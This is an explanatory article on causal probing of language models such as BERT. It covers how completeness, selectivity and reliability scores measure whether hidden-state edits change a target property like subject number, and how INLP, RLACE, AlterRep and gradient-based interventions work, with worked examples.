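# Completeness and selectivity as reliability measures for causal probing interventions

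## Causal probing and the two ways an intervention can fail

Causal probing tests which information a language model relies on when it makes a prediction. The researcher picks one property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, edits the model's internal state so that it encodes a different value of that property, and checks whether the prediction changes. This interpretability method grew out of probing, which reads the internal state without editing it.

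An edit may not fully change the property it targets, or it may also change other properties. In either case, the researcher may learn very little from the new prediction about whether the model uses the targeted property.

### Hidden states, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step that brings in information from other tokens, followed by a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each step adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.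 The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The standard version of BERT, an older model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as singular or plural, from a hidden state, a list of 768 numbers that no one can interpret by eye. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the hidden states from one layer, labels each with the value of the property, trains the classifier to predict the label, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and predicts singular or plural based on the total. The language model does not change during this process.

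In the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", [MASK] marks a missing word. BERT, which learned language by filling such gaps, has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The right answer is "locks" because the verb must agree with "boy". But the plural noun "keys" is next to the gap, and a model that went by the nearest noun would wrongly choose "lock". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) call a noun like "keys" an attractor in *Under the Hood*. Under the usual test, which Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) also apply in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, the model is right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

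Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) based their experiments in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* on sentences of this type. An edit should change the target property, which is the subject's number, without changing the number of "keys", which is a non-target property.

### Why a readable property may go unused

If a probe can read the subject's number from the hidden state at the masked position almost without error, the hidden state contains that information, but the rest of the model may not use it when choosing the verb. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy reflects only how the hidden states relate to the property, not how the model performs its own task.

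Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested how well probes can detect a property that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with singular subjects. Subject number never varied in this data, so tracking it couldn't help the models. Probes still predicted subject number from the models' sentence vectors with 76 to 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 77 to 82 percent for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. This was partly because the models started from word vectors trained earlier on other text, which already contained information about number.

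The rule for picking out singular subjects matched the benchmark's labels only about 88 percent of the time, so some plural subjects probably got into the training data. A synthetic version of the experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers scattered a property through the data as random noise, and the models still encoded it well above chance.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how often the model still produced the right word. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85 percent of the time (always giving the more common answer would score 59 percent), yet deleting that information left word accuracy at about 94 percent. The probe's accuracy for part of speech was not much higher, at 92 percent, but deleting part of speech lowered word accuracy from 94 to 62 percent. Across six properties,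 they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance, though six data points are weak evidence.

The effect of an intervention can also depend on the layer. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, found that every layer of their BERT models encoded whether a word was inside a relative clause. But editing this information changed verb agreement as English grammar predicts only when the edit was made in the middle layers.

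Probes are still a reasonable first filter. A model can't use a property that its hidden states don't contain, so, as Lasri and colleagues put it, extractability is a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. However, a low score may only mean the probe was too simple to find the property.

### Editing the hidden state

Causal probing adds an experiment to the reading. For the boy and his keys it goes like this:

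1. Train a probe to predict the subject's number from the hidden state at the masked position. This is the interventional probe, since it will guide the edit.
2. Run the model on the sentence up to the chosen layer and take the hidden state there, h.
3. Use the probe to compute an edited hidden state, h', that should encode a plural subject. A linear probe divides the space of hidden states in two, with singular on one side and plural on the other, and one way to edit h is to push it across the boundary. (Other algorithms work differently.)
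4. Put h' in the place of h and let the model finish its computation from the next layer on.
5. Compare the new probabilities of "locks" and "lock" with the old ones.

If the model relies on the subject's number, it should now be more likely to predict "lock". If it doesn't rely on number, the edit should make little difference. The sentence and the model's learned weights stay the same.

If the masked position is edited in an early layer, the model may recover the singular number from "boy", because attention lets later layers bring in information from other tokens. For their main comparison, Canby and colleagues therefore edited the masked position in the final layer, where only the output step remains and no other token can supply the missing information.

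In an early experiment of this kind, Giulianelli and colleagues studied an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They used probes to adjust its internal state just after it had processed the subject, and its accuracy on difficult agreement sentences rose sharply. According to Belinkov, the intervention had only a small effect on the model's general performance. That is at least encouraging, since an edit that did widespread damage would be unlikely to improve agreement while leaving general performance mostly intact.

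### Changing a property or removing it

An edit can have one of two goals. A counterfactual intervention changes the value of the target property encoded in the hidden state, here from singular to plural. Concept removal is meant to remove all information about the property, so that h' does not indicate one value over the other.

A simplified hidden state might have only two numbers, the first for the subject and the second for the other noun, where positive means singular and negative means plural. The boy and his keys would be (2, −2). A perfect counterfactual intervention on the subject would change this to (−2, −2), and perfect concept removal would change it to (0, −2). In a real hidden state, a property may be spread over hundreds of numbers and mixed with other properties, and it is not clear that models keep separate representations of the properties linguists care about.

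After removing a concept, researchers mostly look for damage to the model's predictions. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. The deletion clearly removed something important, but the errors don't show much about how the model had been using it.

A counterfactual intervention lets us predict more precisely how the model's output should change. Ravfogel and colleagues used sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", in which the verb should agree with "skater". They edited the model's representation of the masked position so that it encoded being inside the relative clause, where a verb would agree with "officers". If the model follows English grammar, this edit should make "are" more likely, and the opposite edit should make "is" more likely. General damage to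 the representation would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Concept removal can also be hard to detect from a single agreement sentence. About 70 percent of the subjects in Canby and colleagues' test data are singular. A model that has lost the subject's number might default to the singular verb, and so still get "the boy" right. The loss would only show up over many sentences, including some with plural subjects.

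### How a faulty edit misleads

Suppose a researcher applies a counterfactual intervention to the boy's sentence and the model still prefers "locks". This doesn't show that the model ignores the subject's number, because the edit may have only got as far as (0.5, −2). The hidden state would then still encode a singular subject, just more weakly, and even a model that relied only on the subject's number would give the same answer as before. To find out whether "singular" is still readable, the researcher needs a validation probe, which is a second probe that had no part in making the edit.

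Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT and then trained new probes on later layers. When they deleted it from one of the first seven layers, the new probes came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. The deletion had removed only what a linear probe could find, and later layers could apparently rebuild the property from what remained.

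A complete edit rules out one explanation for an unchanged prediction, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may store the same information in a second place, or reach the same answer in a different way.

If the prediction does flip to "lock", the edit may have worked as planned, or it may have produced (−2, −6), which makes the subject plural and also strengthens the plural reading of "keys". A model that relies partly on the nearest noun could switch to "lock" for that reason alone, so the researcher can't attribute the change to the subject. Damage to the non-target property can also hide a real effect. If the edit produced (−2, 2), with "keys" now encoded as singular, the nearest noun would favor "locks" and counteract the subject's effect on the prediction.

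An edit to the subject's number could also change the grammatical number of "keys", because the two properties are correlated in ordinary text. Among Canby and colleagues' test sentences with a noun in this position, that noun is plural in roughly one in seven when the subject is singular and in more than one in four when the subject is plural. The nearer noun is therefore a weak clue to the subject's number. A probe for the subject's number may rely partly on that clue, and an edit that follows the probe will then change both properties.

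Elazar and colleagues had already named both requirements in 2020: completeness, meaning that the edit deals with the whole of the target property, and selectivity, meaning that it leaves the rest of the hidden state intact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, pressed the second worry hardest, with a proof that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the right ones would give perfect accuracy. In August 2024 Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, described the two as a tradeoff, and in the same month Canby and colleagues, with Davies again among the authors, proposed a common way to measure both, which *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since adopted. (Selectivity also has an older meaning in probing research, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels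 and on random ones, which is a different quantity.)

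## How completeness, selectivity and reliability are calculated

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) compares what a probe predicts from the original hidden state h and the edited state h'. Comparing the 768 numbers in each state directly would show how far the edit moved the hidden state, but not how it affected any property. Completeness and selectivity each measure the gap between two sets of predicted probabilities, and reliability combines them into one score. All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

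### The validation probe

Canby and colleagues base their definitions on an imagined oracle probe whose output always matches exactly what the model encodes. It would give "singular" a probability of 1 when the hidden state h clearly encodes a singular subject, and would give singular and plural equal probabilities when h contains nothing about number. No such probe exists, so they train an ordinary one, called the validation probe, to approximate it. For each hidden state, the validation probe outputs a probability for every value of a property, such as 0.95 for singular and 0.05 for plural, and this set of probabilities is its reading. Each property, target or non-target, needs its own validation probe.

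To keep the validation probes independent of the edits, Canby and colleagues train them on 40 percent of the sentences, train the interventional probes on another 40 percent, and test the edits on the remaining 20 percent. They never train a validation probe on edited states, because it might learn to recognize the traces of an edit and work out the original value from them. The language model has had no such training, so the probe would be finding information that the model can't use.

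A validation probe should also pick up information that a linear probe would miss. For their main results, Canby and colleagues use small neural networks with one to three hidden layers, and choose the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* describes the further precaution of removing some of the validation probes' training sentences until the target and non-target properties are roughly independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number could use the number of the nearby noun as a clue. All the scores depend on how closely a real validation probe approximates the ideal one.

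### The distance between two readings

Canby and colleagues measure how far apart two readings are with total variation distance. For each value of the property, take the difference between the two probabilities and ignore the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, summed over all values z

If one reading is 0.9 plural and 0.1 singular and the other is 0.6 and 0.4, the differences are 0.3 and 0.3, and the distance is half their sum, 0.3. The sum is halved because any probability that leaves one value goes to another, so it is counted twice. The distance is 0 when the readings are identical and 1 when each assigns probability 1 to a different value. Any other distance that stays between 0 and 1 would also fit the framework.

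### Completeness

A perfect counterfactual intervention would make the validation probe certain of the new value. Completeness is 1 minus the distance from that goal:

completeness = 1 − TV(reading of h', certainty in the new value)

Completeness equals the probability p that the validation probe assigns to the new value. That probability falls short of its target of 1 by 1 − p, and the probabilities of the other values together exceed their target of 0 by the same amount. Half the total difference is 1 − p, and subtracting this from 1 gives p. For example, if an edit should make "the boy" plural and the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

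Certainty is a slightly odd goal, because the validation probe isn't always certain about ordinary hidden states. In the simplified hidden state with two numbers, the boy and his keys were (2, −2), and a perfect edit to the subject gave (−2, −2). Suppose the probe converts the first number to a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. The unfinished edit to (0.5, −2) then has a completeness of 0.38, and the perfect edit has 0.88. Because completeness doesn't penalize overshooting, an edit to (−6, −2) scores above 0.99, even though it makes the subject much more strongly plural than it was singular.

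If the property has more than two values, the researcher makes one edit for each possible new value and averages the results. For example, if a verb can be in the past, present or future tense and the sentence is in the past, one edit aims for the present and another for the future. If the validation probe gives the intended tense a probability of 0.9 after one edit and 0.6 after the other, completeness is 0.75.

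Concept removal should leave the probe with nothing to go on. The goal here is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the property's k values the same probability, 1/k:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(reading of h', uniform distribution)

A reading over k values can be at most 1 − 1/k from uniform, which is 0.5 for two values. Without the extra factor, a removal edit that left the old value fully intact would therefore still score 0.5. The factor is 2 for two values, which lowers that score to 0. If a removal edit leaves singular at 0.8 and plural at 0.2, the distance from uniform is 0.3, doubling it gives 0.6, and completeness is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The factor is 1.5 for three values, so a reading of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which is about 0.47 from uniform, scores 0.3.

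Both versions of completeness run from 0 to 1, so Canby and colleagues can compare removal methods with counterfactual ones directly, but the two scales aren't quite the same. If the probe gives 0.8 to singular and 0.2 to plural after an edit, the edit scores 0.4 as a removal but only 0.2 as an attempt to make the subject plural. As long as the probe still favors the old value of a two-valued property, the removal score is exactly double the counterfactual score. So the scaling doesn't put removal methods at a disadvantage when an edit falls short, but it does when an edit overshoots. A removal edit that makes the probe certain of "plural" scores 0, because the state is just as informative as before.

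### Why removal aims for an even split

About 70 percent of the subjects in the test sentences are singular, so one could argue that the goal for a probe with no information should be a 70/30 split instead of an even one.

Canby and colleagues agree that the overall frequency of the labels is the right goal in some uses of concept removal. When the aim is to protect a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, researchers check the result by training new probes on the edited states. Even if the edit has removed all information about the attribute, these probes can still learn which label is most common. In causal probing, by contrast, the language model stays frozen and the validation probe is never trained on edited states. The validation probe is also meant to measure what the model encodes, even if that is the wrong value for the sentence. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that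 if h' no longer favors singular over plural, the validation probe's predictions shouldn't either.

The choice affects the score. A removal edit that left every reading at 70/30 would score 1 against the label frequencies but 0.6 against the uniform distribution.

The argument also has a gap, because the validation probe learns from unedited states. If most of those have singular subjects, the probe may learn to favor singular when it has little other information. In a linear probe, for example, the constant added to the weighted sum can reflect the imbalance. Even after a flawless removal, the probe could then assign something like 70% to singular and 30% to plural, which would lower the completeness score by up to 0.4. Training the validation probe on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would reduce this risk.

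### Selectivity

An edit to the subject shouldn't change what the validation probe reads for "keys". Selectivity compares the reading of that non-target property before and after the edit, and the formula is the same for counterfactual interventions and concept removal:

selectivity = 1 − TV(reading of h', reading of h) / m

Here m is the largest possible shift from the original reading, P. Canby and colleagues define it as max(1 − min(P), max(P)), which always equals 1 − min(P) because the smallest and largest probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The shift is largest when the reading moves to complete certainty in the value that originally seemed least likely.

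Suppose the validation probe gives "keys" a 0.9 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.6 afterward. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. Dividing by m makes little difference here, but it matters a lot when the initial probabilities are close to even. If they start at 0.5/0.5, they can't move by more than 0.5, so m is 0.5. A shift all the way to certainty then gives a selectivity of 0, whereas without the division it would be 0.5.

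Selectivity is calculated by comparing the probe's reading after an edit with its original reading, not with the correct answer. If the probe misreads "keys" as singular and the edit leaves that reading unchanged, selectivity is still 1. Making a correct reading more confident lowers the score slightly. In the simplified hidden state, with the same logistic curve, an edit that strengthens "keys" from −2 to −6 has a selectivity of 0.87, while one that flips it from −2 to 2 has a selectivity of 0.14. Yet the strengthening alone could change the model's verb.

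When there are several non-target properties, selectivity is the average of their separate scores. An edit with a selectivity of 0.67 for the number of "keys" and 0.95 for the verb's tense would get 0.81 overall. Averaging can hide serious damage, since an edit that completely reverses one property out of ten and leaves the other nine alone still scores 0.9. The score also covers only the properties that researchers choose to measure. In their main experiments, Canby and colleagues measure only one non-target property, the number of the other noun, and only about one in six test sentences has such a noun just before the gap.

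### Reliability

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S):

reliability = 2 × C × S / (C + S)

A completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.67 give a reliability of about 0.77. If the removal edit with a completeness of 0.4 had the same selectivity, its reliability would be 0.5.

Canby and colleagues take the idea of using a harmonic mean from the F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true positives that it finds. A classifier that always answers "positive" has perfect recall but may have very low precision, in which case its F1 is low. Similarly, an edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but completeness close to 0. The ordinary average of those two scores would be about 0.5, but their harmonic mean is close to 0.

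Other useless or destructive edits score higher. The scores below are for two binary properties and a validation probe that, before the edit, gave one value of each property a probability near 1.

| What the edit does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual: flips both properties | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual: leaves both readings at 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
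| Counterfactual: leaves the target at 50/50 and the other property intact | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Removal: leaves both readings at 50/50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A counterfactual edit with a completeness of 0.5 has not given the subject a new grammatical number, because the probe is at chance between singular and plural. With perfect selectivity, the edit still gets a reliability of 0.67. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* reports such a case for AlterRep, a method that pushes a hidden state across the boundaries of linear probes, applied to Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters. On one set of sentences, which tested whether reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves" agree with the subject, AlterRep had a completeness of 0.50, a selectivity of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.67.

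An average completeness of 0.50 can mean either that every reading was 50/50 or that the edit worked perfectly on half of the examples and failed on the rest. The second case would happen, for instance, if the edit pushed every hidden state toward plural, whatever the intended value was, in a test set with equal numbers of singular and plural targets.

The last row of the table is a problem for removal methods in particular. An edit that erased everything in the hidden state would leave the ideal validation probe at 50/50 on both properties. Such an edit could not show whether the model relies on the subject's number, yet its reliability would be 0.67. The score is this high partly because the non-target property has only two values. With k values, erasing a property that the probe was certain about before the edit gives a selectivity of 1/k. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* uses non-target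 properties with three or five categories, so the same edit would have a selectivity of only 0.33 or 0.2 there. Selectivity scores are therefore hard to compare between experiments with different numbers of categories.

### Averaging first or last

The reliability formula can apply to a single hidden state, but a method's score combines its average completeness and average selectivity over many sentences. This can give a higher score than averaging the reliability of each sentence. Suppose an edit does nothing on half of the sentences and flips both the subject and "keys" on the other half. Each sentence alone has a reliability of 0, because either completeness or selectivity is 0. But both averages are 0.5, so the method's reliability is 0.5.

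The same issue comes up with F1 scores for classifiers with several categories. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that researchers were using two different formulas under one name. One takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each category and then averages the results. The other averages precision and recall across categories first and then takes the harmonic mean. Averaging first never gives the lower result, and the difference can be as large as 0.5. In one example with two categories, averaging first gives 0.505 and the other formula gives 0.02. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that a score based on averages can't be broken down into a contribution from each category.

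The same mathematics applies to completeness and selectivity, with sentences in place of categories. A method that is far too weak on some sentences and far too destructive on others can score as well as one that makes moderate errors of both kinds on every sentence, even if none of the first method's edits is usable. Opitz and Burst recommend taking the harmonic means first and then averaging them. Canby and colleagues couldn't do that for most of their sentences, which have no second noun and so no selectivity score, but they could for the rest.

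Researchers who study activation steering, which edits hidden states to control what a model writes, sometimes take the harmonic mean before averaging over responses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rate each response on whether it expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They score each response as the harmonic mean of its three ratings, or 0 if any rating is 0, and then average the scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026) follows the same order when it combines ratings for fluency and instruction-following.

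### One number or the pair

A reliability of 0.67 can come from a completeness of 0.5 and a selectivity of 1, from 0.67 on both, or from a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.5. These results call for different interpretations because completeness matters more when the model's prediction stays the same, and selectivity matters more when it changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it always gives them equal weight.

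High reliability scores are easier to interpret because they set a minimum for both completeness and selectivity. If either average is 0.5 or lower, reliability can't be above 0.67, even when the other is perfect. To be sure that both are above 0.8, a researcher would need a reliability of about 0.89.

A single number is still useful for choosing how strong an edit should be. Stronger edits generally raise completeness and lower selectivity, so Canby and colleagues compare methods at the strength where each one's reliability is highest. They also plot selectivity against completeness at every strength to show what the single number leaves out. Yang and colleagues likewise use their combined score to choose one strength for some experiments, but they compare the methods' main effects and side effects by plotting a curve over a range of strengths, ending where the intended concept comes through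 most clearly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength on the evaluation data can make a method look somewhat better than it is. For causal probing, the safest practice is to use reliability to choose a strength and then report completeness and selectivity separately at that strength.

### The other meaning of selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use "selectivity" for a property of a probe, and their experiments don't edit hidden states. They wanted to know whether a probe's high accuracy reflects information in the hidden states or only the probe's own ability to memorize. To test this, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for example, has the same meaningless label in every sentence. A probe can only learn these labels by memorizing each word's label. Its selectivity is its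 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

For part-of-speech tagging, a small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real labels, 97.2 percent, but only 71.2 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26 points. On a task about grammatical links between words, one network scored slightly higher on the random labels than on the real ones, giving a selectivity of −0.7.

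Advice based on this measure can conflict with what a validation probe must do. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that are bad at memorizing, which are often simple ones. Canby and colleagues choose more powerful networks because they want the probe to detect any remaining trace of a property.

Hewitt and Liang's meaning of selectivity is still common. Barez and colleagues use it in their 2026 review, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version based on AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. In that paper, a selectivity of 0.28 is the gap between a real probe and a control probe and is a good result, whereas in Canby and colleagues' framework it would mean that an edit had badly damaged a non-target property.

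Canby and colleagues take their meaning of selectivity from Elazar and colleagues, who tested it differently. After deleting a property from BERT's hidden states, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the later part of the model. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop. For part of speech, giving the label back raised word accuracy from 62 to 97 percent. This is above the original 94 percent because retraining with the extra input adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been deleted. For dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, accuracy fell from 94 to 7 percent and recovered only to 74 percent, so the deletion had probably removed other information too.

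*Amnesic Probing* warns that a full recovery doesn't prove the deletion spared everything else, because the retrained model may have learned to compensate. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) still uses the test, applying it to newer removal methods. The test needs labels only for the target property and can reveal damage that nobody thought to look for. Canby and colleagues' version requires labels for each non-target property, but it involves no retraining and shows which property the edit changed.

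## The interventions compared and what makes each one stronger

Canby and colleagues compare six interventions. INLP and RLACE remove a property by deleting some directions from the hidden state. AlterRep pushes the state across the boundaries of linear probes. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use gradients to search for a limited change to the state that makes a probe predict a new value of the property. All six rely on an interventional probe, unlike HDMI, a newer method. Each of the six also has a strength setting, a number that controls how large the edit is.

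The simplified hidden state for the boy and his keys, (2, −2), shows how they differ. Suppose the interventional probe is linear, with weights w = (3, 1), and predicts a singular subject if its score is positive. For this state the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The probe gives the number of "keys" a weight of 1 because the two nouns' numbers are correlated.

The state splits into two perpendicular parts. The part along the probe's weights is (w·h / w·w) × w, where w·h is the score and w·w is 9 + 1 = 10. That gives 0.4 × (3, 1) = (1.2, 0.4). The rest is (0.8, −2.4), which the probe scores 0. All the vectors with a score of 0 make up the probe's nullspace.

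### INLP

INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, keeps only the part in the nullspace. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract the part along the probe's weights from every hidden state: h' = h − (w·h / w·w) × w.
3. Train a new probe on the results and repeat, for r rounds in all.

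One round turns (2, −2) into (0.8, −2.4). The probe that guided the edit no longer separates singular from plural, but the first number is still positive. A validation probe that reads each noun from its own number, using the same logistic curve as before, would give singular a probability of 0.69, so completeness is 0.62. The edit has also made "keys" slightly more plural, moving the second number from −2 to −2.4. Both errors occur because the guiding probe puts some weight on the second number. With weights of (1, 0), the edit would have given (0, −2), which is perfect removal.

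A second round would delete the only direction left and produce (0, 0), erasing both nouns. Deleting one direction out of 768 in a real hidden state matters much less. Canby and colleagues try ranks from 0 to 40. For a two-valued property, the rank r is the number of directions removed, so even their strongest setting deletes only about 5 percent of the directions.

Each new probe is at right angles to the earlier ones because it is trained on states with those directions already removed. Because the early rounds find the strongest signals, a higher rank should raise completeness quickly at first and then more slowly, while each round still removes some of the rest of the state.

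Ravfogel and colleagues show that one round moves each state to the nearest point in the nullspace, and that the distance between two states shrinks by no more than their difference along the deleted direction. If the probe scores two states as equally singular, the distance between them doesn't change. This limits the geometric damage, but it doesn't protect any particular property, since information about "keys" may lie along the deleted direction.

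INLP also removes only information that linear probes can find. On word vectors labeled by gender association, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent. Completeness may therefore stay low even after more rounds if the validation probe can also detect nonlinear information.

### RLACE

INLP picks its directions one at a time, and the direction that predicts a property best isn't always the best one to delete. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove this for linear regression. Their method, RLACE, instead chooses all r directions together through a minimax game:

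minimize over probes θ, maximize over projections P: Σ loss(label, prediction of θ from P·h)

The sum runs over the training examples, and P can be any projection that deletes r directions. One side of the game adjusts the linear probe to predict the property as well as possible, while the other adjusts the projection to make the probe fail. The set of allowed projections is awkward to search, so RLACE works with a smoother set that contains it and takes gradient steps for the two sides in turn. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP and RLACE as different constructions with the same aim, which is to leave linear probes with nothing to use. (Others need no such loop. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the edit, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a single projection.)

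The rank again sets the strength, but its effect is different. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and checked how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
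| INLP, rank 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, rank 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE, rank 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| RLACE, rank 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

RLACE removed all the linear information about gender by erasing one direction, so erasing another 99 could only damage other information. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest rank that removes the target information. With RLACE, raising the rank further may add little completeness and mostly reduce selectivity.

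Even a perfect solution to the game can leave the edit incomplete for individual sentences. Suppose that singular and plural are equally common for both nouns, and that the two nouns have the same number in two thirds of sentences. The average state is then (2, 0.67) for singular subjects and (−2, −0.67) for plural ones, and the difference between these averages lies along (3, 1). Deleting that direction makes the averages equal, so a new linear probe can't get a lower loss than guessing. This fully achieves RLACE's goal at rank 1, but the boy's sentence is still at (0.8, −2.4), with a completeness of 0.62.

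### AlterRep

Ravfogel and colleagues built AlterRep on top of INLP for their 2021 study of relative clauses. INLP discards the part of the state along each probe's weights. AlterRep puts it back, pointing toward the new value. With weights scaled to length 1 and positive scores meaning singular, the edit toward plural is:

h' = h_N − α × Σ |w·h| × w

Here h_N is what INLP would leave, and the sum runs over all of INLP's probes. For an edit toward singular, the minus sign becomes a plus. (The original paper writes the formula with powers of −1 instead of absolute values, but the result is the same.)

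The example has one probe, and the part of the state along its weights is (1.2, 0.4). With α = 1, the edited state is (0.8, −2.4) − (1.2, 0.4) = (−0.4, −2.8), the mirror image of the original across the probe's boundary. The interventional probe's score goes from 4 to −4, but the validation probe gives plural a probability of only 0.60, because some of the movement went into "keys". With α = 4, the default in the 2021 paper, the state becomes (−4, −4) and completeness rises to 0.98.

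Ravfogel and colleagues prove that after the edit every INLP probe predicts the new value, for any positive value of the strength setting α. The proof depends on the probes being at right angles, so that moving the state along one probe's weights doesn't affect the others' scores. α therefore controls only how far past the boundaries the state goes. A state close to a boundary moves only a little, because α multiplies its original distance from the boundary.

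Large values of α can create states that the model never produces on its own. In the original experiments, α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, α = 6 began to increase errors in control sentences where the edit should have had no effect. A second setting is the number of INLP probes, which the 2021 paper sets to eight because more probes cover the property more fully but add directions less related to it.

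Canby and colleagues' appendix gives the AlterRep formula with h in place of the final w, which would make it a different method. In the example with α = 1, this version would give about (−1.73, 0.13), which also turns "keys" slightly singular. With several probes, it would reverse every prediction, including those that already matched the new value, and so break the guarantee. The h is probably a misprint, because the original proof uses w and their main text describes the original method. But we can't tell from the formula alone what their code did.

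### Gradient methods

A linear probe has the same weights everywhere, so there is one obvious direction to push the hidden state. A multilayer probe's boundary can curve, so the best direction depends on where the hidden state is. Gradient methods find that direction by calculating how the probe's loss for the new value would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used this idea without limiting the size of the change. They repeatedly adjusted the hidden state to lower the probe's loss until 5,000 updates in a row brought no improvement. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, added a limit, epsilon (ε), on how much each number in the hidden state may change. The task is then to find the state inside a box around h that has the lowest loss for the new value.

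**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

h' = h − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the new value)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however little it matters to the probe. With the linear probe from the example, both signs are positive, so an edit toward plural subtracts ε from both numbers. With ε = 1.5, the state becomes (0.5, −3.5). The interventional probe's score is now −2, which means plural, but the subject's own number, 0.5, still means singular. Making the subject fully plural takes ε = 4, which changes the state to (−2, −6) and moves "keys" by 4 as well.

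The published formulas disagree about whether to add or subtract the gradient step. The method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which adds the step to raise the loss for the correct label and fool an image classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) subtracts it, because reaching a chosen new label requires lowering that label's loss. Davies and colleagues describe lowering the loss for the new value but print a plus sign, which taken literally would make "boy" more singular. Canby and colleagues also print a plus sign, which is correct if the label in their formula is the old value, since with two values, raising the loss for one lowers it for the other.

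**PGD** (projected gradient descent) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a number outside the box, PGD moves it back to the edge. Davies and colleagues use 40 steps of size ε/10, and Canby and colleagues also use 40. With a linear probe, the gradient's signs never change, so PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. PGD can do better when the probe's boundary curves, because FGSM's single long step may overshoot.

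**AutoAttack** runs several attacks under the same limit. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. A third, Square, tries random changes without using gradients, up to 5,000 in these experiments. Using several attacks makes AutoAttack less likely to fail just because one search method got stuck.

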